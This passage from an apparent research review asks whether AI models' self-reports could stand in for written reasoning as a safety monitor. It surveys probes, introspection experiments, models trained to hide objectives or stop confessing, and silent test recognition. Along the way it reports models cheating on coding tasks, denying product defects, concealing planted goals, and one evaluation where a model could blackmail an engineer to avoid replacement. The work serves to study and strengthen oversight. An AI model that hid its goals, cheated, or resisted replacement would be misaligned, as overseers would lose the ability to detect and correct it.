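| Written reasoning | 0.89 (−0.03) | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.64 (−0.04) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| Latent, CODI | 0.83 (−0.06) | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.63 (−0.14) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| Latent, SIM-CoT | 0.79 (−0.10) | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.57 (−0.20) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

Both latent versions lost more than the written version in every column, and the probe on SIM-CoT did little better than guessing on new everyday questions. The missing text can't fully explain this, because the probe on the version with no reasoning still scored 0.88 on those questions. A safety monitor will face situations that its developers didn't include in its training, so losses on new data matter more than a good score on familiar data.

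Written reasoning could also be monitored without labelled examples. When Ferreira and colleagues gave it to an ordinary language model with only an instruction, the model scored 0.87 on the new maths problems, almost as well as the trained text monitor. A probe has to learn from examples of the behaviour it looks for, so it can't be trained on misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

### What small models can tell a frontier developer

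Ferreira and colleagues tested one small model and one kind of hint, which they had trained the model to use. They didn't test recurrent depth, the form of latent reasoning already in commercial products. They also cite evidence that latent models of this kind can answer everyday questions just as well without their hidden steps, so the experiment may provide little evidence about hidden reasoning on those questions.

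More importantly, using the hint took no reasoning. The version that answered immediately got 99.6% of the maths problems right with a hint, compared with about 25% without one. The hint was therefore similar to METR's easiest clues. The experiment included no misbehaviour that takes many steps, so it doesn't show that a monitor could detect a long hidden plan as easily as a long written one.

The result disproves the claim that monitoring always fails when the written reasoning disappears, and it shows that probes deserve serious testing. A frontier developer could repeat the experiment on its own models, using tasks that need long reasoning. But the detection rates don't transfer to a model hundreds of times larger. The result also isn't evidence for self-reports, because none of the monitors involved asking the model what it had been thinking.

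### Training can improve written reasoning

Training can change how well written reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues trained models to make their reasoning more informative about what they do next. For each prompt, they collected several pieces of reasoning and the answers that followed. They then compared how likely each answer was given its own reasoning with its average likelihood across all the reasoning for that prompt. They rewarded the model when an answer's own reasoning made it more predictable, and concentrated the training on the least informative reasoning.

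A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning. They don't use a monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or avoid any particular one.

They tried the method on two models whose written reasoning had become a poor guide to their behaviour:

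| | Misbehaviour the monitor caught, before | After | How often the model misbehaved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming tasks | 1.4% | 37.4% | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Denying product defects to customers | 39.5% | 93.1% | 55.6% | 24.5% |

False alarms on the programming tasks rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the monitor caught more cheating (54.5%), but false alarms reached 20.1%. The improvement on the programming tasks was large, but most of the remaining cheating still went undetected, so training doesn't make every model's reasoning a good safeguard.

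Monitoring also improved for models with no such damage. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a monitor could predict from part of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be unsafe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. It rose by about five percentage points on two similar benchmarks.

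Fu and colleagues tried three other training methods on three small models, using three monitors to judge the results. Their version of OpenAI's score rose in all 27 combinations, and a stricter version based on the lower bound rose in 26. In one example, a model played a product manager whose "privacy-friendly" app collected users' data. It wrote in its reasoning that it must refuse to deceive people, then advertised the app's privacy anyway. The monitors recognised that pressure for downloads had influenced the answer in only one of 12 judgements before training, but in all 12 after training with any of the three methods. Training made the reasoning more revealing, but the models still advertised the app's privacy.

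Neither group has shown that these gains would last in a frontier model. Anwar and colleagues haven't tested whether the gains survive further training, and Fu and colleagues didn't test models that were trying to conceal something. One of Fu and colleagues' methods also rewards the model according to a monitor's judgement of its reasoning, which might teach a more capable model to hide things.

Even so, a developer should compare self-reports with the written reasoning its model could produce after suitable training, not only with what it produces now. If a monitor reading the written reasoning catches 80 of 100 cases today and would catch 88 after training, a developer relying on self-reports that catch 80 would miss 8 more cases than it needed to. Training may also weaken the case for latent reasoning as a way to save tokens. When Anwar and colleagues applied their method to the model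 they had trained to reason briefly, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. A developer that wants to use fewer tokens could try shorter written reasoning first.

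## The track record of models' reports about their own processing

A developer who wanted to replace written reasoning with self-reports could cite experiments going back to at least 2024. These experiments are hard to design because a false report can look just like a true one. A model asked how it reached an answer usually gives a sensible account, and it might give the same account if it had reached the answer some other way.

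*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku misreported how it had added 36 and 59. The researchers traced the model's computations and found that one pathway estimated roughly how large the sum was while another worked out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method also gives 95, so nobody could have found the mistake without looking inside the model.

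A reader can't learn much from what an explanation omits, either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation omits something that changed the answer, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used that influence, or may have used it without mentioning it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report has to be accurate. It has to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model can't have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. And the model has to have registered the state as a state, rather than just producing a word that happened to be active. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.

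A monitor would not need the last condition if the reports were reliably right. But the condition affects how widely a good test result applies, because a model that passes by using a narrow shortcut may fail when the question changes.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey put a concept into the model himself so that he could check whether its report was true. To represent a concept such as dust, he recorded the model's activations (its internal numbers) just before it answered "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for other words. He added the result to the model's activations at one layer and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt explained that researchers might inject thoughts this way.

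A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, named the right concept and was coherent. The model also had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with nothing injected, none of the nine production models claimed to detect anything. Lindsey also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions. This didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, so a general bias towards yes doesn't explain the result.

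Some of the failures are worrying for anyone who wants to use self-reports as a safeguard. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model replied: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the same reply in which the model reported detecting nothing. Even successful reports often included details about what the injection felt like, which Lindsey couldn't verify and thinks may be invented.

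The result also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% with an injection. Only 2 of its 50 responses to injections suggested that it had recognised the concept. Monitoring for an unknown kind of misbehaviour is more like this test than the main experiment.

Another of Lindsey's experiments gives better evidence that reports can draw on earlier internal states. He forced the model to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said it was an accident, but if he had injected the concept of bread before the forced answer, it more often said the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the concept afterwards didn't have this effect. The model was apparently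 checking what it had been about to say, and a useful self-report needs that kind of access.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Other researchers have reproduced the main result on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models often detected that something had happened, and neither gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But they often named the wrong concept, and "apple" was a common guess. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms.

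In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could pass by tracking either. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept.

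Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the original version of the test. With only two choices, they often classified the obsessive prompt as an injected thought. Singh and colleagues then added a third choice, for changes made through the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to attribute changes to its activations, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. The researchers conclude that passing the original test doesn't show that models can introspect, but they don't rule out that models can.

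Researchers have also re-examined experiments in which models seemed to predict labels calculated from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models, so the models could have predicted the labels from the question alone, without access to their hidden states.

A self-report that reveals only that something is unusual could still be useful by prompting a monitor to look more closely, but someone would then have to find out what was unusual. Written reasoning often includes that information, such as the name of the file that the model plans to delete.

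Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how well OLMo 3 32B, an open model, could locate a change to its own activations. They gave it nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the lowest layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they made an equally strong change six layers higher.

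A model may not need much self-knowledge to reach even the higher figure. A probe, a simple classifier like the one Ferreira and colleagues used as a monitor, found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time from the same model's activations. The same kind of probe got 37.2% on an untrained version of the network, so the architecture alone carries some of the information forward. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the answer is easy to read from the activations, and that a model can report it without having broader access to its own computation.

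A model can also fail to report information that is easy to find in its activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials. But a probe reading the activations could tell whether Ferrara had made a change, with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another.

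One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, but it expressed less confidence in that answer when he had altered its computation. The alteration therefore affected a number in the model's output but not the answer that a monitor would normally read.

Ferrara's largest model was less than half the size of the open models that succeeded in the experiments by Singh and Rubin, which may explain part of the disagreement. His result is weak evidence about the largest commercial models, but it gives developers a reason to try probes as well as questions, since the probes recovered information that the models' answers didn't contain.

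### Reports on ordinary processing

Models in daily use don't have concepts injected into them, so a developer would want to know how well a model can report on its ordinary processing. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could predict their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as what an answer's second character would be. After training on this task, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts about that behaviour.

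The advantage disappeared for some properties of longer responses. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its answer internally and then report on the simulation, which would work only for answers short enough to compute in one forward pass. If they are right, the method fails on long reasoning, where losing the written steps matters most. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a user's follow-up question would sway them.

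A model might also appear to introspect only because it resembles other models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to rule this out with 21 open models. They measured which of two sentences each model gave a higher probability, then asked it which was the better English sentence. If a model could inspect its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random start.

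The models' answers did not pass such a test, because each model's answers matched its own probabilities only about as well as similarity between models would predict, with no extra benefit from being the same model. Within each model, answers and probabilities agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although both usually favored the grammatical sentence. Asking a model about grammar therefore showed what it knew about grammar, but not which preferences it used when writing.

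The most encouraging results for self-reports come from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary characters. One character, Macbeth, was shopping for a flat, and the researchers gave him random weights between −100 and +100 for five features, such as size and ceiling height. The model saw his choices but not the weights. The researchers then used new choices the model made to estimate the weights it was using, and asked it in separate conversations to state them.

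The correlation between the weights the models reported and the ones they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Versions of the models without this training had correlations near zero, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. The researchers then gave the models examples of correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result of about 0.80 for people in similar studies.

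This training also helped with choices that the researchers hadn't taught the models to make. On those choices, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. However, the improvement was still limited to one kind of decision.

A correlation of 0.74 means the reports account for about 55% of the variation in the weights (0.74² ≈ 0.55). Such reports could help identify a model's main preferences, but the correlation doesn't measure the share of dangerous motives they would miss. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training may have given the models a stored description of their preferences along with the preferences, and that description wouldn't help a model report a plan it had formed a minute earlier.

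### The results together

| Study and model | What the model reported on | How researchers knew the truth | Correct reports | False alarms | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | A concept in its activations | They injected it | About 20% | 0 in 100 | Best layer and strength, with the experiment explained |
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Anything unusual | They injected a concept | 2 in 50 | Said yes 20% of the time with nothing injected | No explanation |
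| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen and Llama | A concept in their activations | They injected it | Often detected, but often misnamed | 0 in 30 and 0 in 50 | Detection varied by layer |
| Singh and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B | Whether a change came through its activations or the text | They made the change | Near chance | Often blamed its activations for changes in the text | Three choices |
| Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B | Which of nine sentences they had altered | They altered it | 89.6% or 37.7%, against 11.1% by chance | Not measured | Depended on the layer |
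| Ferrara, eight open models | Whether its computation had changed | He changed it | No better than guessing | About as frequent as correct detections | No special training |
| Ferrara, one trained model | The same | He changed it | 100 in 100 | 0 in 100 | Trained on this kind of change |
| Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o | The weights behind its choices | They estimated them from its choices | Correlation of 0.54, or 0.74 after training | Not applicable | Choices with five factors |
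| Song and colleagues, 21 open models | Their judgements of sentences | They measured the models' probabilities | No sign of special self-knowledge | Not applicable | No special training |
| Binder and colleagues, several models | Their own future answers | They compared the actual answers | Better than other models, except in some longer answers | Not applicable | Trained on this task |
| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku | How it added two numbers | They traced the computation | Wrong | Not applicable | One worked example |

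Some models can report, at rates above chance, that something has disturbed their activations and roughly where it happened. Less often, they can report what it was. After suitable training, they can also report stable preferences and some features of short answers. Models do worst at reporting how they reached an answer, which is what a monitor would ask about if it no longer had the written reasoning.

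In several of the injection experiments, models rarely reported an injection that hadn't happened, but they often missed ones that had. Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials like Lindsey's and injects a concept in half of them. If the model names 10 of the 50 injected concepts and denies an injection in the other 90 trials, 40 of those denials are wrong. A denial therefore lowers the chance that a concept was injected only from 50% to 44%. When the model does name a concept, it is almost certainly right.

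These results could therefore justify adding self-reports to written reasoning, but not replacing written reasoning with them. A developer who made that replacement would be relying on the reports that reveal nothing wrong, which carried very little information in Lindsey's experiment.

Better models and more training might change this. Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest and most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, although capability didn't predict success among the other models. Lindsey ran these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and none of the experiments in the table used a frontier model from 2026, so current models could do considerably better.

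Training after the initial learning phase seems to matter more than a model's age. Without it, none of the models Lindsey tested did better than chance on the injection task, and Macar and colleagues attribute the ability mostly to later training. But some of that training may suppress reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the internal pattern that leads a model to refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

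Direct training can have a large effect. Ferrara's trained model detected all 100 changes, including some in directions not used in training, and raised no false alarms. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may give a model a mechanism for one task without a general ability to inspect itself. A developer who trained a model to detect injected concepts would still need to show that it could report a plan to cheat.

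Small changes to the prompt can also undo a good result. In *Latent Introspection*, Llama-70B's accuracy at detecting earlier injections fell from 75.2% to 37.9% when the prompt included a document explaining that models can introspect, although similar help raised a Qwen model's accuracy.

### Models that reason in hidden states

None of the experiments in the table used a model built for latent reasoning. Neither did *Latent Introspection*, despite its name, since its models are ordinary transformers. But in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to reason in hidden states and then put those states into words, which is close to what a developer would need.

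Their model works much like Coconut while it solves a problem. Afterwards, the same model receives its hidden states from that work, with an instruction to write out the reasoning in them. This input leaves out the original question, so the model can't solve the problem again from the text. Training rewards it for giving the right answer and for writing steps that match reference steps.

This design deals with one weakness of ordinary self-reports, because any details in the explanation have to come from the hidden states or from what the model learned in training. But the explanation may still not describe what produced the answer. The hidden states could hold a copy of the textbook working alongside a different calculation that the model used, as in the case of Claude 3.5 Haiku and addition. The model also still has access to the question when it answers, so the answer may depend very little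 on the hidden states. Similarly, Coconut did almost as well on logic puzzles when Hao and colleagues replaced its hidden states with blank tokens.

The need for reference steps is a bigger problem for safety. People can write out the correct steps of a maths problem and train a model to match them, but they can't do this for a deceptive plan that the model has formed itself. The developer would have to hope that training on harmless problems made the model report harmful reasoning too.

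Researchers have also tried reading hidden reasoning from outside. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model with a separate decoder that turns its hidden states into written steps. The decoder recovered every intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more than the other methods tested did. The researchers then changed an intermediate value in the problem to see whether the decoded steps and the answer would change to match. The decoded steps usually included the new value, and the answer agreed with them far more often than it did when the other methods were used.

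That is better evidence than a plausible explanation, because the researchers checked whether the report changed along with the reasoning. But a decoder's output isn't a self-report, and a decoder that misses at least one step on about half of all maths problems is still a weak substitute for reading the written reasoning.

It's unclear whether models with recurrent depth, the design in commercial use, have hidden steps to report. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded the hidden states of Geiping and colleagues' looped model during arithmetic problems and found little evidence of a chain of intermediate results. The decoding may have missed the steps, or the model may compute answers in a way that doesn't divide into steps as people would write them. If the model gave a neat list of steps when asked for its working, there would be good reason to doubt the list.

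### What a developer would have to assume

These results don't justify claims about long hidden reasoning in a commercial model. The experiments in the table mostly concern a single planted concept, a choice among a few options or a short answer. Zhao and colleagues come closer to testing long reasoning, since their model reports several steps. But their tasks are maths problems and image descriptions, with reference answers available for training.

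A model that reports single steps accurately could still often make a mistake when reporting a longer chain. If it reported each step correctly 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would report all the steps of a ten-step plan correctly only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A monitor might not need every step, but it would need the ones that revealed the plan's purpose.

In the experiments in the table, the models also had no reason to conceal what they were asked about, such as the word "dust" being injected into their activations or a preference for high ceilings when choosing on Macbeth's behalf. Song and colleagues cite a study in which models trained to write insecure computer code admitted this when asked. That is closer to misbehaviour, but the training hadn't rewarded the models for concealing it. Experiments like these measure whether a model can report something, but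 a safeguard also depends on the model reporting it when it has a reason not to.

Better introspection could make concealment easier. Lindsey told models to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while copying out a sentence. In Opus 4.1, the concept was active in the middle layers but had faded by the last one, so it had little effect on the output. The concept faded less in older models. Lindsey warns that models with more access to their own states might become better at deceiving people, though he doesn't describe this result as deception.

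Latent reasoning also leaves less to check a report against, because the hidden states, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out, have no inherent meaning as text. With an ordinary model, a developer can at least compare the reasoning it wrote before the answer with the report it gives afterwards.

A developer citing the current record would therefore assume that success carries over to a different architecture, to much longer reasoning and to things the model might hide. Even smaller extrapolations look risky. When Rubin and colleagues changed only the layer, keeping the model, task and injection strength the same, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

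Suppose the developer made those assumptions anyway and applied Lindsey's 20% to the earlier example, where a monitor caught 50 of 100 cases of sabotage from actions alone and 80 with written reasoning. If self-reports revealed 20% of the 50 cases the monitor missed from actions alone, it would catch 60 in total. If they revealed 4%, the rate when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment, it would catch 52. To match written reasoning, the reports would have to reveal 30 of the 50, or 60%.

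The true figure could be higher than 20%, because an injected concept is an artificial disturbance, and a model might find it easier to report a goal it had been pursuing for hours. But it might also have learned to leave that goal out.

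## What a convincing test of self-reports would contain

A developer who wants to rely on self-reports needs to know how often they reveal what a model did. Researchers have built most of the parts of a test that could measure this, but for other purposes, and no published study seems to combine them all.

### What the model is reporting on

A model that has just finished a company's accounts could report which records it used, what it was trying to achieve, what it planned to do next, or whether it thought the job was a test. For each of these claims, an experimenter needs a different way to set up the task so that the true answer is known.

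| What the model reports | How an experimenter can know the truth | Published precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Information it used | Change the information and see whether the answer changes | Many studies, including some of self-reports |
| Goal it pursued | Give the model a hidden objective | Several studies, including some of self-reports |
| Plan for later steps | Change the plan inside the model and see whether the later steps change | Studies of tools that read activations |
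| Test recognition | Train the model to mark its answer whenever it recognises a test | A study of tools that read activations |

A test has to score each kind of report separately, because a model can be good at one and bad at another. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it hidden goals, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. The model nearly always admitted having a hidden goal, but it did so whether or not it had achieved the goal, so its reports reflected its instructions rather than its actions. It also did worse when the question was about harm.

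Results can differ even within one kind of claim. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Scoring the four claims separately is not part of any published standard, and the case for it is inferred from results like these.

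### Arranging the truth

Karvonen and colleagues also show how to check a claim about the information a model used. They asked Gemma-3-27B to explain code that called a function with the numbers 10 and 2. The function returns values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 answer in 30 contained the mistake. A report that blamed the names would therefore be verifiably correct.

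One method counts a change to the prompt as mattering if it shifts the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering if it shifts the rate by 15 or less. It excludes the cases in between. A full investigation of one behaviour costs about $1 to $2, so a developer could afford thousands. But the method shows only that something in the prompt affected the answer, and can't confirm a model's description of its internal steps.

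To test a model's reports of its hidden reasoning steps, an experimenter has to plant an intermediate result. Hao and colleagues found with Coconut that hidden states can contain such results, but *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) cites findings that models can bypass them. The experimenter therefore has to show that the model uses the planted result before scoring a report of it.

Activation patching can do this. Researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used this method on a latent-reasoning model. In the earlier sum about pencils, researchers could run a version with 25 boxes instead of 23 and copy the hidden state containing the first product, 300, into the original run. If the model uses that state, its answer changes from 22 to 25. An accurate report would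 then give the first product as 300, but a model that made up its working from the question would still write 276. Using patching to check self-reports is an inference from the published method.

The test also has to plant results in the earlier loops, where most of the hidden reasoning happens. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) injected concepts into Ouro, a looped model, and asked it about them. Ouro got better at naming a concept only when it was injected in the final loop, so a test that planted results only in that loop would make the reports look better than they are.

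A probe can't replace the model's report in this test, because the model may be unable to access the information the probe detects. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the same caution about looped models.

Plans are harder to arrange, but a rhyming experiment shows one way to do it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and used the edited version to alter the model's activations. The model then switched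 to the new rhyme about half the time. A self-report test could stop the model after the first line, with and without the alteration, and ask what word it was planning to use.

### Planting a goal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues had given a hidden objective in 2025. The model was trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI models' answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases while concealing that it was doing so. An investigator could notice the chocolate in the model's recipes without discovering the objective, so the researchers counted an investigation as successful only if it found that the model knew about the biases.

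Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the idea more widely in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. At first the models often confessed when asked. The researchers collected prompts that produced confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The models then confessed much less often but still behaved as before.

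A test of self-reports needs models from before and after that second round of training. If a model confesses to its behaviour before that round, it can describe the behaviour, so any later silence is more likely to be concealment than ignorance. A developer that tested only the confessing models would learn little about how a model behaves once it has learned to hide something.

Developers should also plant goals in more than one way. When a model had learned a hidden behaviour from documents describing it, one of Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing methods found the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations. The method helped much less when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when the researchers had also used their stronger training against confession. The study tested auditors rather than self-reports, but a model that has read a description of its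 own goal could plausibly report it more easily.

### Controls

The test should include trials in which the model has nothing to report. If half the trials contain a hidden goal, a model that confesses every time gets an F1 score of 0.67, although its confessions don't show which trials contain one. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same tasks without a hidden goal. The F1 score rose from 0 before training to 0.98 afterwards, and false confessions stayed at 1% or below, so the model had not simply learned to confess every time.

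Another control is an outside model that sees only the inputs and outputs. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if they had produced a piece of text at a high or low "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The models did no better than guessing or than another model judging the same text. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' own explanations predicted their behaviour better than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answers. Given these mixed findings, a developer can't assume either result for its own model.

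Models predict similar models better, as Lindsey notes, so an outside model from an unrelated family may be too easy for self-reports to beat. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter standard, proposed by Song and colleagues, under which self-reports must beat any method that an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. A developer can't try every method, but it could use several outside models, including a close relative of the one it is testing, and compare the self-reports with the best model's predictions.

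An exact copy of the tested model isn't always a proper outsider, because a copy of an ordinary transformer recomputes the same hidden states when it rereads the transcript word for word. With a model like Coconut, the fed-back hidden states aren't in the transcript, so researchers can withhold them from the copy.

A developer may train a model to report on itself, since training has produced some of the best results so far, but the training should exclude the tasks and reports in the final test. Li and colleagues trained on conversations with two questions and tested on tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, which is a demanding change. If a developer instead trains the model on corrected versions of its failed test reports, the next score will partly measure how well the model learned those corrections. The developer should therefore keep some tasks out of all training and replace them once it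 has used their results to change the model, though no study here states this as a rule.

The scoring rules also have to be set in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues marked 22 audit reports by hand, adjusted their automatic grader until it agreed with them, and then froze it before scoring all the reports. The questions have to be set in advance too. Li and colleagues got the most information by starting with a multiple-choice question and moving on to open ones. When they dropped the opening question and made the next one more open-ended, the model denied or refused more often. A developer should test the questions that its monitor will actually ask, and give the model the same number of chances to answer as it will have in use. Sheshadri and colleagues let their auditor make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and counted a success if any was right. That rule is reasonable for an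 investigator but too lenient for a monitor that has to act on one report.

### When honesty is costly

A model may report honestly in a test because it loses nothing by doing so. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a confession after their main answer and rewarded honesty separately from success at the task. The models then rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. Separating the rewards is a sensible way to train honest reports, but it removes an incentive to hide misbehaviour, and a test should include that incentive.

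Li and colleagues applied a different kind of pressure by telling the model to keep its goal secret and, in some runs, giving it an innocent cover story. On three of the four tasks, the cover story made no difference to how much of the real goal the model revealed. But instructing a model to keep a secret is different from rewarding it for doing so. A model trained to be honest might reveal its goal despite the instruction, yet still distort its reports if earlier training had rewarded it for that.

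A developer could therefore run the same trials with and without a rule that an admission of cheating scores zero. This proposal is a further inference, and the developer would have to check that the model responds to the rule. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, a note in the prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward. When the user asked for an odd number, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model. A stronger test would use models that had lost reward for honest admissions during training.

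### One trial from start to finish

In a hypothetical test, a latent-reasoning model has to calculate a small firm's closing balance from 240 payment records. Its instructions forbid it to use anything else, but the folder also contains a notes file with the right answer, £48,210. The model gives that answer and writes no reasoning.

The model could have copied that answer or done the sum. To find out which, the researchers run the task 30 more times with the notes changed to say £48,910. The model answers £48,910 in 27 of those runs, so they label the task as one where it copies. Under Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds, they use that label if at least 15 answers change, conclude that the model did the sum if no more than 4 change, and drop the task if the number falls in between. The label describes what the model usually does, so it could still be wrong about the original run.

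The researchers then ask the original model how it got the balance. They have written the marking scheme before seeing any reports.

| The model's report | Mark if it copied | Mark if it did the sum |
|---|---|---|
| "I took the figure from the notes." | Catch | False alarm |
| "I added up the payments." | Miss | Correct |
| "I added up the payments and checked the total against the notes." | Miss, because the notes decided the answer | Correct, because the notes didn't decide the answer |
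| "I took the figure from an email." (There was no email.) | Miss, though it might still alert a monitor | False alarm |
| "I can't tell how I got it." | Miss | No false alarm, but no reassurance either |

A grader could easily mark the third report too generously, counting it as an admission because it mentions the notes. But the report describes the work as the model's own, so a monitor that relied on it would detect a small breach of the instructions and miss the copying.

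Next, the researchers give an outside model the instructions, the folder and the answer, and ask it whether the first model copied. Suppose they do this for 100 tasks where the first model copied and 100 where it did the sum. The self-reports correctly identify 70 cases of copying and the outside model identifies 45, perhaps by relying on the first model's tendency to copy when the records are long. Each also wrongly flags 5 of the tasks where the first model did the sum. The self-reports therefore get credit for 70 − 45 = 25 cases in 100. If the outside model had also identified 70, the self-reports would get no credit.

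In the test, a correct report is useful however the model produced it. But a monitor could have made the outside model's guess without asking for a report, and that guess depends on clues in the task. When a hidden plan leaves no such clues, only the other 25 catches are evidence that the model can report it.

The researchers then repeat the trials, telling the model that it will score zero if it admits to copying. If the self-reports now catch only 30 cases, a monitor would do better to use the outside model, which catches 45. The researchers would also need separate trials for the model's goal, its plans and whether it recognizes that it is being tested, because an honest answer about the notes isn't evidence about any of these.

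### Whether the results carry over to real use

A model might recognise the bookkeeping task as a test and report more honestly than it would in an ordinary job. Developers often check the written reasoning for signs of this recognition, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals that separated test questions from real conversations in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of recognition. Across individual prompts, the internal signal and the stated recognition were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.19.

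Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and used their tool to describe the activation at each one. They counted a response as showing recognition if another model found a sign of it in any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed recognition in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never stated that it was being tested. It said so in more than 5% of responses in only one evaluation, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

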